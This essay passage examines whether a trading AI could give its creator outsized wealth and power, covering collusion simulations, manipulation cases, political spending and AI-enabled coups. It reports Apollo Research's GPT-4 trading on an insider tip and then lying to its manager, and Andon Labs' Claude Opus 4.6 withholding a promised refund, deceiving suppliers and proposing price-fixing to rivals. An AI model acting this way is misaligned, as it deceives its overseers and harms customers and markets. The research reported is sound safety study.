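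Itay Goldstein, who co-wrote the original study, thinks we can learn a lot about real markets from the results. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (2026), a paper for the European Central Bank, he points out that people may behave differently in a laboratory, whereas a program has no awareness of being in one. This is a good argument about the program, but it doesn't make the simulated market realistic. Real markets contain many firms with different software, while most of the simulations have only two speculators.

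Having more rivals increases the gain from colluding but makes the group harder to hold together. If ten traders shared the idea in the example, and the price impact of each share stayed the same, they would earn three times as much by forming a cartel as by competing. But the collusion index in Dou and colleagues' simulations falls as the group grows. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports a similar problem among language models that set product prices. Three models raised prices by 36%, but five raised them by only 3%. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented lasting coordination.

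Later work on trading has produced mixed results. In *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) trained ten pairs of deep-learning programs, with each program having to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps. All did better than they would have by competing. The researchers then forced one program to make a first trade that would have paid off if its rival had not reacted. The rival sold faster, and in all 10,000 tests this cost the first program more than it had gained. However, the market had only two traders and almost no random price movement. An earlier paper by the same researchers found that programs behaved almost competitively unless they could remember recent prices and their own trades.

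Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, looked for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one program to trade more aggressively in the copy, and comparing its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Their Q-learning traders came close to cartel behaviour, with an index of 0.86 based on how aggressively they traded. But the rival did not react to cheating, and cheating was profitable. This fits the original study by Dou and colleagues, which found only the learning bias where investors who ignore the news were scarce. Tran and Yu's market had no such investors. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, told to maximise its total profit in the same market, traded almost exactly as aggressively as expected under competition.

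Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because the programs have no agreement and no intent. The objection is reasonable for the noisy market, where each program simply trades badly, but weaker for the quiet one, where the programs' reactions make competition unprofitable. Either way, a creator with one serious rival can gain at most 12.5% from collusion in this model, which would not make an ordinary trading firm dominant.

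### Moving a price on purpose

Market impact is normally a cost, but a manipulator tries to profit from it. The obvious way is to buy until the price rises and then sell, but selling pushes the price back down. The $100 million order in the earlier example raises the price by 0.2%, at an average cost of 0.13%, and about a third of the rise typically disappears once the order ends. Selling then pushes the price down by another 0.2%, so the average sale price is roughly the starting price. The round trip loses about $133,000 before fees.

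Manipulation therefore needs another source of profit, which could be people who buy because the price has risen. In a follow-up study, Dou, Goldstein and Ji let their programs plan ahead and added trend followers to the market. As Goldstein describes it, the programs responded to good news by buying together, without communicating, until the price rose too far, then sold while the trend followers were still buying.

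In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), the abstract of a talk on this research, Dou explains why such a scheme is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the price is far too high, each program can gain by abandoning the plan. If one program prevents a large bubble from forming, the others can do little to punish it. The programs overcame both problems in the simulations when there was enough trend following. Real trend followers may be harder to exploit reliably, since the fastest versions of their strategy have earned little since 2009 and investors can stop using it.

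Manipulation can also pay if the trader holds a second, larger position whose value depends on the manipulated price. India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused Jane Street of this in an interim order in July 2025. SEBI's main example is 17 January 2024, when it says the firm bought about $525 million of bank shares and related futures in the morning, pushing up an index of bank shares. Meanwhile, the firm built an options position about seven times as large that would gain if the index fell. It then sold the shares and futures. SEBI calculated that Jane Street lost about $7 million on the shares and futures and made about $88 million on the options.

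In an interim order, SEBI temporarily barred Jane Street from the Indian market and told it to give up 48.4 billion rupees (about $567 million) in alleged unlawful gains. The order's findings are preliminary. Jane Street denied manipulating prices and said it had been doing ordinary arbitrage, buying shares because they were cheap compared with the prices that the options implied. The firm put the money in escrow, and SEBI lifted the ban later that month. In September 2025 Jane Street appealed to a tribunal, arguing that SEBI had withheld documents it needed for its defence.

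The disputed gains were about 1.4% of Jane Street's revenue for 2025, so they explain little of its wealth even if SEBI is right. SEBI did not need to show that a machine had devised the strategy, but a narrow trading AI could in principle learn something similar, because the alleged scheme consists only of buying and selling. If the creator lets the AI trade both shares and options and rewards it only for total profit, a loss on the shares will not count against the strategy as long as the options earn more than the shares lose.

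### Insider tips and broken promises

Other offences require a system that can read messages and write reports. In 2023 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio. The model's manager told it that the firm was struggling and needed better results. Another trader at the firm then sent it a tip about an unannounced merger. The model had been told that the firm did not allow insider trading, but it traded on the tip in about three quarters of the runs. When it reported to the manager, it usually hid the tip and gave an innocent reason for the trade, such as market trends.

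Nobody had told GPT-4 to break the law or to lie. It made the trade less often when the researchers reduced the pressure or increased the risk of being caught. The test used one artificial story and a model that is now several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But it does show that a model may break a rule it understands in order to reach a target.

Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents run businesses, has given newer models a broader test, in which they operate a simulated vending machine for a year. Each model starts with $500, buys stock by email, sets prices and answers customers. It is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance, which is very close to telling it to maximise wealth.

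In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, a record at the time. The model told a customer that it would refund $3.50 and then kept the money. It also exaggerated its orders and its loyalty to suppliers to get better prices. In a version with several competing machines, it emailed its rivals to propose fixed prices, and they raised theirs. When one rival ran short of stock, the model sold it chocolate bars at a large markup.

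This is limited evidence, because the instructions invited ruthless behaviour and Andon Labs saw signs that the model knew it was in a simulation. A model that would cheat imaginary customers might treat real ones better. Unlike the Q-learning programs, though, this model proposed an explicit price-fixing agreement in writing, which in a real business would leave investigators the kind of evidence they normally look for.

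A narrow price forecaster couldn't have written those emails. It could still profit from a crime if its creator fed it stolen company results, but then the creator would have decided to break the law.

### How others can stop a trader

A trader can also try to buy so much of something that others have to pay whatever price the trader asks. The brothers Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, tried this with silver. With their partners, they accumulated well over 100 million ounces in metal and futures contracts, partly with borrowed money. Silver rose from about $6 an ounce in early 1979 to nearly $50 in January 1980. People who had sold silver for future delivery faced enormous losses, because they had to find the metal or buy back their contracts.

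The exchanges then changed the rules. The main silver exchange in New York limited how many contracts one trader could hold, and later in January allowed only trades that reduced existing positions. With few new buyers, the price collapsed. On 27 March it fell below $11, and the Hunts couldn't meet their brokers' demands for cash. Banks arranged a loan of $1.1 billion to prevent wider damage. In 1988 the brothers went bankrupt after a jury found that they had conspired to manipulate the market.

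Their position gave them power over other traders for a few months, but it depended on exchanges that could change the rules and lenders that could demand repayment. A trading AI would also depend on exchanges and lenders, however good its forecasts were.

An exchange can even cancel trades that broke no rule. On 8 March 2022 the price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange more than doubled within hours, to over $100,000 a tonne, as traders who had bet on a fall rushed to buy. The exchange stopped trading and cancelled about $12 billion of that day's trades, arguing that the price no longer reflected the real market and that several of its members might otherwise have defaulted. The hedge fund Elliott sued for $456 million and the trading firm Jane Street for about $15 million, but English judges sided with the exchange.

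Position limits cap how much of a futures contract one trader may hold. American brokers must check orders against size and credit limits before sending them to an exchange, and they can disconnect a customer whose software malfunctions. These controls work best against a single large position or a sudden flood of orders. They do little against two programs that each trade slightly less than they would if they were competing, because each order looks normal.

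In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI models might learn that they make more money when markets are under stress, and act to make stress more likely. It also considered whether models could collude or manipulate prices without their managers intending or knowing it. These were warnings about the future, not reports of cases the committee had found. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI could either destabilise the financial system or make it more stable.

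### Who is liable if nobody intended it?

A program can't be fined or imprisoned, and whether its creator is liable for what it does depends on the offence and the country. European and British rules against market abuse focus largely on effects, such as whether trades give a false impression of supply or demand, and regulators can often act without proving intent. American manipulation cases usually require evidence that somebody acted deliberately or recklessly. A creator who didn't foresee the behaviour therefore has a better defence in America, at least the first time, but could look reckless if they see signs of manipulation and leave the system running.

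Regulators can also punish a firm for lacking controls instead of for manipulation. The SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million for failing to have adequate safeguards, although nobody there had wanted its faulty program to buy billions of dollars of shares. The same approach could work against a firm that lets a learning system trade without testing how the system makes money.

Collusion between separate programs is the hardest case. Dou and colleagues write that antitrust enforcement looks for communication or evidence of shared intent, so programs that learn to cooperate from prices alone largely escape it. Goldstein thinks this approach may have to change as more traders are algorithms. But a law against the outcome alone could penalise firms whose programs are merely cautious, and Tran and Yu show that profits can look the same whether or not anyone is enforcing a cartel. Their test could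 help tell these cases apart, but a regulator would need copies of the firms' programs to run it.

Regulators could instead restrict the software. Programs that can't remember past prices can't punish one another for abandoning the collusion. But Dou and colleagues warn that simpler programs may become more prone to the learning bias, which would keep earning them the extra profit.

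## When does trading wealth become power over other people?

A trading system gives its creator only money. To gain outsized power, the creator has to use that money to make decisions that other people cannot easily refuse or reverse. Rich people have tried to do this by buying companies, funding politicians and betting against a government's policy. A firm that handled most of the world's trading might also gain power simply because others depended on it.

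### Buying companies

An investor whose shares carry most of the votes can choose a company's directors. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, investors trade $500 million of its shares a day, and the price typically moves 2% a day. Under the square-root law, buying 5% of the company would raise the price by about 6%, and it would take about five months if the investor bought a tenth of the daily volume. At the same rate, buying half would take four years and raise the price by about 20%, although nobody has tested the law on purchases that large.

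The buyer could not keep a large stake secret. In America, an investor who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares and may want to influence the company must disclose the stake within five business days. Britain's disclosure threshold is 3%, and a buyer who reaches 30% must normally offer to buy everyone else's shares.

When Elon Musk disclosed in April 2022 that he owned about 9% of Twitter, its shares rose 27% in a day. (The SEC later sued him, alleging that he disclosed the stake 11 days late and saved at least $150 million.) Twitter's directors then adopted a poison pill, which would let every other shareholder buy new shares at half price if Musk's stake went above 15%. If each of them had bought one new share for every share they owned, a 15% stake would have shrunk to about 8%. Ten days later the directors agreed to sell him the company for $44 billion, 38% above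 the price before he disclosed his stake. At that premium, the trading firm Jane Street's entire 2025 revenue would buy one company with a market value of about $29 billion.

Some companies are not for sale at any premium. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but has most of the votes because his shares carry ten votes each. Larry Page stepped down as head of Google's parent company, Alphabet, but is still a controlling shareholder, according to Scripps News' *Elon Musk tops Forbes’ list of wealthiest Americans*.

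Governments can also stop a purchase. Competition authorities review large mergers and can go to court to block them. They would seldom stop a trader from buying a first newspaper or steel company, but they might stop one who tried to buy all its competitors too. In January 2025 President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying US Steel on national security grounds. His successor allowed the deal only after the American government got a special share that lets it veto some of US Steel's decisions.

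The owner of a small stake can change a company's board if enough other shareholders agree. In 2021 the hedge fund Engine No. 1 held about 0.02% of ExxonMobil and won three board seats because large fund managers voted for its candidates. But a creator who depends on other shareholders' votes can't impose anything on them.

### Paying for politics

Several people who made their fortunes from trading have become major political donors. The sums below are approximate and cover only donations that the donors had to disclose.

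| Donor | Year and sum | What the money supported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Mercer | 2016, $25 million | Republicans, including Ted Cruz and then Donald Trump | Cruz lost the nomination, Trump won the presidency |
| Jim Simons | 2016, $25 million | Democrats, including Hillary Clinton | Clinton lost |
| Ken Griffin | 2020, $54 million | Campaign against higher income tax on the rich in Illinois | Voters rejected the tax |
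| Ken Griffin | 2022, $50 million | Richard Irvin's campaign for governor of Illinois | Irvin came third in the Republican primary |
| Ken Griffin | 2024, $100 million | Republicans, mostly in races for Congress | Republicans won both houses |

Mercer and Simons both got rich from Renaissance. Other Renaissance executives also gave heavily to Democrats, as Econlib notes, so profits from the same trading system paid for opposing campaigns. Mercer had influence beyond his donations because he had also put at least $10 million into the news site Breitbart and about $15 million into Cambridge Analytica, a firm that targeted political advertising. Breitbart's chairman, Steve Bannon, went on to run Trump's campaign. But after colleagues and clients protested against his politics, Mercer announced in November 2017 that he would step down as co-head of Renaissance and sell his stake in Breitbart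 to his daughters.

Griffin's success in Illinois is also hard to credit to his money alone, since the state's billionaire governor, J. B. Pritzker, spent slightly more in favour of the tax. In 2025 Griffin publicly opposed Trump's tariffs but could not stop them.

Individual cases like these can't show whether money buys policy in general. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the government's decisions on 1,779 proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 with the views of interest groups, people on middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income. The government adopted a change about 45% of the time when four fifths of the affluent group supported it, and 18% of the time when only one fifth did. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the views of people on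 middle incomes made almost no difference.

Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the policy proposals studied. In the 185 cases where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. The study provides little evidence about billionaires, because it represents the affluent by households at the 90th percentile, which earned only about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars.

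There is better evidence that donations buy access. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet the attendees when the group revealed that they were donors. Donors who get a meeting may still not get the law they want. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003) that if donations reliably bought policy, companies would give far more, since the government spends trillions of dollars a year.

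### Betting against a government

George Soros put direct pressure on a government by trading. In 1990 Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism and promised to keep the pound above about 2.78 German marks. Germany then raised interest rates to control inflation after reunification. Britain had to keep its rates high too, even in a recession, because investors would otherwise have sold pounds for marks. Many traders doubted the government would keep doing this for long.

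Soros's Quantum fund borrowed pounds and sold them, building a position of about $10 billion by September 1992. The pound was already near its lowest permitted price, so it had little room to rise. The fund might have lost 2%, or $200 million, including interest, if the peg held, and could expect to make 10% or more if it broke, so the bet was worth making if the peg had more than a one in six chance of breaking.

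On 16 September the Bank of England used its foreign reserves to buy pounds. The government raised interest rates from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%. That evening it left the mechanism. Soros made about $1 billion, and the Treasury later estimated that the episode had cost Britain £3.3 billion.

This was real power, because the government had to leave the mechanism and Britain never rejoined. But Soros was only one of many sellers, and he succeeded because the government had promised to buy pounds at a price the economy could not support. He also had no say in the policy that replaced the peg.

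In 1998 speculators bet against both Hong Kong's currency and its shares. The authorities let interest rates rise and spent about $15 billion buying shares. The currency kept its peg to the US dollar, and the government later sold the shares at a profit.

Attacks like these have become harder because most rich countries no longer promise to keep their currencies at a fixed price. The currency market is also about ten times as large as in 1992, with $9.6 trillion of trading a day in April 2025. But governments still depend on investors to buy their bonds. When Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts in September 2022 without explaining how it would pay for them, investors sold British bonds, and she resigned within weeks. The pressure came from thousands of sellers, including pension funds that needed cash urgently, and no single trader could have stopped it.

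### Controlling what others need

Even a market maker as large as Citadel Securities depends on brokers, who can send their orders elsewhere. Brokers did so after Knight Capital's software failed in 2012, and the market continued without Knight.

A firm that handled 90% of trading would be harder to replace, especially if its former competitors had dismissed their staff. Charging customers an extra 0.01% on $1 trillion of daily trading would bring in $25 billion a year. The firm could also warn a government that a new rule would force it to stop trading. If no competitor could take over quickly, pension funds might be unable to sell shares and companies unable to raise money, so the government might give in.

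The banker J. P. Morgan had this kind of power during the Panic of 1907, when America had no central bank. He and his associates decided which troubled firms to save, and he kept other bankers in his library until they agreed to contribute. His power came mainly from his position, which let him persuade others to put up money. When he died in 1913, he left about $80 million, far less than the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller had. Congress created the Federal Reserve later that year, partly so the country would no longer depend on a private banker.

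A modern firm in that position would face much closer supervision. In 1985 a software fault left the Bank of New York unable to deliver government bonds it was handling for other firms. The Federal Reserve lent it about $23 billion overnight because the bond market could not easily function without the bank. Its successor, BNY, is now the only bank providing the full settlement service for dealers in US government bonds. BNY earns fees from this, but supervisors can examine its accounts and order changes.

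The government would be in a weaker position if only the dominant firm's AI could do the work. Officials could take over the firm's offices and still not know how to run its models. They could require a working backup or limit any one firm's share of trading, but they would have to act before the firm became indispensable.

### Trading fortunes and company fortunes

People who own large companies are much richer than people who trade. The table gives Forbes estimates, as reported in Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026), CBS News' *Here are the Pittsburgh billionaires on Forbes' world's richest people list* (2026) and Larkin's *NY Mets’ and Point72 owner Cohen keeps top Forbes spot in CT* (2026).

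| Person | Main business | Fortune | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Tesla and SpaceX | $890 billion | December |
| Jeff Bezos | Amazon | $377 billion | December |
| Warren Buffett | Berkshire Hathaway, an owner of companies | $158 billion | December |
| Jeff Yass | Susquehanna, a trading firm | $67.4 billion | March |
| Steve Cohen | Point72, a hedge fund | $26.7 billion | October |
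| David Tepper | Appaloosa, a hedge fund | $23.7 billion | March |

Musk is about 13 times as rich as Yass, and even Yass made some of his money from his firm's early investment in TikTok's parent company, not from trading. The 25 best-paid hedge fund managers earned a record $36.6 billion between them in 2025, according to Institutional Investor (2026). Musk's fortune grew by about $441 billion in the year to November 2026, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026). That is about 12 times what the 25 managers earned together.

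Founders can become richer than traders partly because a company's share price includes profits it has not made yet. If a company earns $10 billion a year and investors value it at 30 times its profit, a founder who owns all of it already has shares worth $300 billion. A trader who makes $10 billion a year needs 30 years to collect that much, ignoring interest. Investors would pay less for a trading firm with the same profit, because its staff can leave, its secrets can leak and it can lose $15 billion in a month. A company can also reinvest its profits in serving more customers, whereas a trading system eventually reaches a limit on how much money it can trade profitably.

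The gap looks larger than it is because trading firms are mostly private and often have many owners. If Jane Street kept up its profit from the first quarter of 2026, it would earn about $41 billion a year. Valued at 25 times that profit, it would be worth about $1 trillion, but no one person owns it.

A trader's wealth is often easier to spend than a company owner's, since the largest company fortunes are mostly shares that their owners can't quickly sell. But a company can give its owner power that a trader's cash can't buy. In 2022 Ukraine's army relied on SpaceX's Starlink satellites to communicate, and Musk used his control of the company to refuse a request for coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

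### What seizing power would take

Bostrom calls the most extreme kind of power a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The lead needed depends on what everyone else has. According to the encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that being able to destroy the world may fall well short of being able to dominate it, since a ruler may also have to be safe from attack.

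Someone with such an advantage may not use it. After the Second World War only America had nuclear weapons, but it did not try to conquer the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* gives Bostrom's explanation that people are reluctant to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, while an artificial system might not share that reluctance. A machine that maximises expected wealth would take the bet if its chance of winning were slightly above half. But a narrow trading system can bet only the money in its account, so its creator would have to decide whether to risk a war.

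A small group could also take over a single country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that rulers need other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can refuse to carry out orders and workers can strike. When Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow in August 1991, their coup collapsed within three days, partly because key units would not attack the parliament building.

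AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three ways to seize power with AI. Plotters could turn an existing army's AI systems against the government, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. Davidson and his co-authors worry especially about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader or have loyalties their developers have hidden. They also worry that a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

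Money alone does not give its owner power over other people, because people who are paid can still refuse. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian businessman, sent thousands of experienced soldiers from his Wagner group towards Moscow in June 2023. He called off the march within a day, and two months later he died in a plane crash. His case is weak evidence of what a private fortune can achieve, since the Russian state had paid for much of Wagner.

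The East India Company is a better example of a business that came to rule people. This British trading company governed much of India and had an army of about 200,000 men in the early 1800s, roughly twice the size of Britain's own. But it traded goods under a royal charter, and taxes on Indian land paid for much of its army. The British state took over its territories in 1858. A modern trader would have no such charter, and few governments would let anyone build a private army of that size.

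A trading fortune could still help pay for the computers, robots and engineers that a private AI-controlled force would need. The power would then come from systems that can fight or govern, which a narrow trading AI cannot do. The creator would also have to obtain those systems without a government or supplier interfering.

### Influence without a coup

A creator can gain outsized power without defeating a state. Someone who spends decades shaping the law, the news and the ownership of important companies may end up with influence that is very hard to reverse, even if every step is legal.

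A fortune of $100 billion that earns 5% a year provides $5 billion a year without shrinking. Over two years that is $10 billion, about two thirds of all spending on the 2024 American federal elections. Spending that much would not guarantee victory, because a second billion dollars of advertising has less effect than the first. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion on his 2020 presidential campaign and won only the contest in American Samoa. But a patient donor can pay for think tanks, lawsuits and local candidates instead, and try again after each defeat.

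A rich family can also buy news organisations. Nairametrics reports that Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison and his son David played a major role in the merger of Paramount and Skydance, which led to a reported $110 billion acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery. Those companies' news channels include CBS News and CNN. The Ellisons made their money in software, but a trader could also buy a newspaper or television network. Owning one network is not outsized power, because viewers can still change channel and journalists can resign. The danger is greater when the owner also funds the politicians who decide whether to approve the next merger.

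### Taxing, seizing and regulating

Taxes can slow the growth of a fortune, though they may not stop it. At 10% a year, $10 billion grows to about $174 billion in 30 years. A 2% annual wealth tax would reduce that to about $95 billion.

Traders have also found ways to pay less tax. According to Econlib, the American tax authority said that Medallion's basket options had let Simons and other Renaissance executives underpay by $6.8 billion. They agreed in 2021 to pay as much as $7 billion, including interest and penalties, so the tax worked, but many years late. *Meet the Billionaire and Rising GOP Mega-Donor Who’s Gaming the Tax System* (Elliott, Eisinger and colleagues, 2022) reports that Yass avoided $1 billion in taxes and gave money to campaigns to cut taxes further.

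States can also seize a fortune, because most of it exists as records at banks, brokers and share registries that have to obey the law. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, more than four times Yass's fortune. But a government can use the same power against its critics. Russia arrested its richest man, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in 2003 after he had funded opposition parties. The state eventually took control of most of his oil company, which ended his influence and strengthened President Vladimir Putin.

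Regulators can limit what a firm trades, require it to hold more capital or withdraw its licence. But they may act too late if they do not know how large a private firm has become. A firm facing strict rules in one country can also move some of its trading to another. Politicians who depend on the owner's donations may weaken the rules or appoint sympathetic regulators.

California's November 2026 vote on a wealth tax combined several of these problems. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat it (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). Google co-founder Sergey Brin alone gave $102 million (Ynetnews, 2026, *The ‘Avengers’ won*). That was about 0.04% of his fortune of roughly $260 billion, while the tax would have cost him around $13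 billion if he had not moved to Nevada before the cut-off date. A Stanford study cited by CBS News found that departing billionaires had put about $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth, out of the tax's reach.

The proposal lost with 48% of the vote, so the spending could have decided the result even if its effect was small. But WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* notes that the state's Democratic governor also opposed the tax, and that the same voters extended a higher income tax on top earners. They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from taxing financial assets in future. Only another popular vote can override the ban, and the union behind the wealth tax plans to try again in 2028.

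## How does the answer change if the system can act outside markets?

The system considered so far can only trade, so other people's pricing errors limit what it can earn. A system that could also investigate companies, invent things or run a business would depend less on those errors. But each new ability makes it less narrow and harder for its creator to control.

### From reading the news to running a company

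The smallest extension is to let the system read everything public, including company filings, court records, patents and local news in every language. Prices of large companies react to news too quickly for this to help much, and rivals can read the same documents with similar models. The system might do better with small companies that few professionals follow, but it couldn't put much money into them. Suppose a share has $5 million of daily trading and 3% volatility, and the system finds that it is priced 2% too low. An order limited to 10% of the daily volume, or $500,000, makes about $6,800. A 0.2% edge on the share with $10 billion of daily trading earns about ten times as much.

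This system can still only place orders, so it remains narrow unless a general language model does the reading.

The word "narrow" stops being true altogether at the next step, when the system does its own research. It might telephone suppliers, test a company's products, or pay people to count the lorries leaving a factory, all of which involve acting outside the market. This can give it information that nobody else has. (Paying an employee for unpublished results would be illegal.)

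Even important research may earn little. In January 2023 Hindenburg Research, a small American firm that bet against companies it accused of fraud, published a report on the Indian conglomerate Adani. Adani denied the accusations, but its companies lost more than $100 billion in market value. Hindenburg later said it had made about $4 million, mainly through a partner that placed the bet.

A system that makes scientific discoveries could bet on their consequences before announcing them, which Eli Whitney failed to do. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, had such an opportunity. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a powerful model that it had apparently trained very cheaply. A week later, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% in a day because investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. Anyone who had shorted $1 billion of those shares would have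 made about $170 million that day. There is no public evidence that High-Flyer did so, and the bet would have been hard to time, since the shares fell a week after the release and recovered within months.

American law generally lets people trade on their own discoveries. But if a drug company paid the AI's owner to analyse a clinical trial with it, the owner couldn't legally trade on the results in secret.

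The last step is to found and run companies, which forum members thought would be more lucrative than any trade. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the system invents a drug that will cut the value of a $100 billion competitor by 30%. Investors trade $500 million of the competitor's shares a day, with 2% daily volatility. If the system shorts $1 billion of them over a month, its average cost under the square-root law is about 2%, so it makes roughly $280 million before the cost of buying the shares back. A company that sold the drug and took over the competitor's lost profits might be worth $30 billion, more than 100 times what the trade made.

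The drug company would need years of trials, factories and official approval, and it might fail, so the real advantage is smaller. The owner could also run the company and trade at the same time. But customers who benefit from a drug will keep buying it, while a trader gains from people who would avoid the trade if they knew better.

One forum member speculated that a system that only trades might learn to communicate with people by moving share prices, if it had a good enough model of the world. This seems far-fetched, but even an unintelligent system can influence people by paying them. Bitcoin is only a set of rules that rewards people for running computers, and companies have designed special chips and built data centres to collect the rewards. A trading system whose profits go only to its creator cannot pay people to work for it in this way.

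### AI companies and trading firms in 2026

Trading firms' revenues currently compare well with those of the companies that build general AI. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Jane Street made more than $40 billion in the first seven months of the year, despite its July loss. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* (2026), compared with Hudson River's $11.4 billion.

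The difference in profit is much larger. Hudson River made a profit of $7.4 billion in the second quarter. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic told investors that its adjusted operating income was positive.

AI companies have more room to grow than trading firms, though. Employers worldwide spend more than $50 trillion a year on labour. An AI company paid 1% of that to do some of the work would take in $500 billion a year, over twelve times Jane Street's 2025 revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had already grown more than 14-fold in a year.

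### Why AI companies sell access to their models

In 2019 an interviewer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, how the company would make money. Altman said "we have no idea how we may one day generate revenue", as quoted in the journalist Brian Merchant's report for the AI Now Institute. The company had made investors a soft promise that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask it how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, according to the transcript in Levine's *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* (2025).

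OpenAI ended up selling subscriptions instead. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it introduced them "because we needed a way to pay for the compute", according to Dagens' *From subscriptions to royalties*. Subscriptions suit a company with large bills because they bring in money every month. Trading profits are less predictable, and most language-model agents in public trials have lost money.

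Competition also gives AI companies a reason to sell their best models, since a company that kept its best model to itself would lose customers to rivals with models nearly as good. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that this could change, because a company with a narrow lead might do better to keep its newest model and use it to build products that competitors can't match. One or two companies with a long lead would do best to sell their models at a high price. According to the article, five, six or seven companies may now share the top, which suggests that any lead would be short. Altman rejected the idea of keeping the best models, saying "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing."

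An AI company could also profit from discoveries without trading on them. Friar suggested that OpenAI might receive a share of sales if its tools helped a drug company develop a successful medicine. Kevin Weil, a senior OpenAI employee, later said the company was not doing this and that any such deal would be with a large organisation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. A share of a new drug's sales could be worth far more to OpenAI than betting against the drug's competitors.

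An AI company could sell access to one model and use a better, unreleased one to trade. But its customers include trading firms, which might leave if they thought the company was competing with them or learning from their questions.

DeepMind, a leading AI company owned by Google, tried to build a trading system. In 2015 it began talks with the asset manager BlackRock about using AI to trade, and it later continued alone with more than 20 researchers and engineers. Its system sometimes beat the market in simulations, but the project quietly ended. Former employees say that the complexity of markets was a problem and that the company's founder, Demis Hassabis, had other priorities.

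The evidence that trading firms invest in AI is better. High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, used the fund's money and chips to start DeepSeek in 2023. DeepSeek lets anyone download its main models, which suggests Liang doesn't think they are the source of High-Flyer's edge. XTX has announced more than €1 billion of spending on data centres in Finland. Besides its stake in Anthropic, Jane Street owns part of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. IBTimes UK reports that gains on such stakes contributed to Jane Street's record first quarter. These firms can profit from general AI even if it never trades well.

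### Six months ahead of everyone else

Suppose one company has a system with an edge of 0.8% on every American share, while its best rival has an edge of 0.2%. The lead lasts six months, or 126 trading days. If shares move exactly 2% a day, the leader predicts the direction correctly on 70% of days and the rival on 55%. As in the earlier estimates, trading is $1 trillion a day and Y is 1. Profit rises with the cube of the edge, so the leader, with four times the rival's edge, earns 64 times as much.

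| Assumptions | Profit in six months |
|---|---|
| Best rival, if selling is free | $0.8 billion |
| Leader, if selling is free | $54 billion |
| Leader, if selling is free and it trades at most 10% of daily volume | $48 billion |
| Leader, if selling costs as much as buying | $13 billion |
| Leader, if selling costs as much as buying and Y doubles | $3.4 billion |

The $13 billion is a better estimate than the $54 billion because it includes the cost of selling, which lowers the leader's best order to 4% of the daily volume. The $54 billion is unrealistic because the leader would have to buy 16% of the daily volume, which is beyond the range where the square-root law is reliable.

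Other traders would react, which is why the last row doubles Y. Market makers would notice they were losing money every day and would offer fewer shares or worse prices. The leader also might not have a new forecast for every share each day. With one forecast per share each week, its $13 billion would fall to about $2.7 billion.

Margin, the money that brokers require as security, would slow down a leader without much capital. If its brokers allow four dollars of shares for each dollar it owns, the leader needs $10 billion of its own money to buy $40 billion of shares a day and hold them until the next day. A leader that reinvests everything and earns the expected amount every day would turn $1 billion into about $10 billion over the six months, or $10 million into about $400 million.

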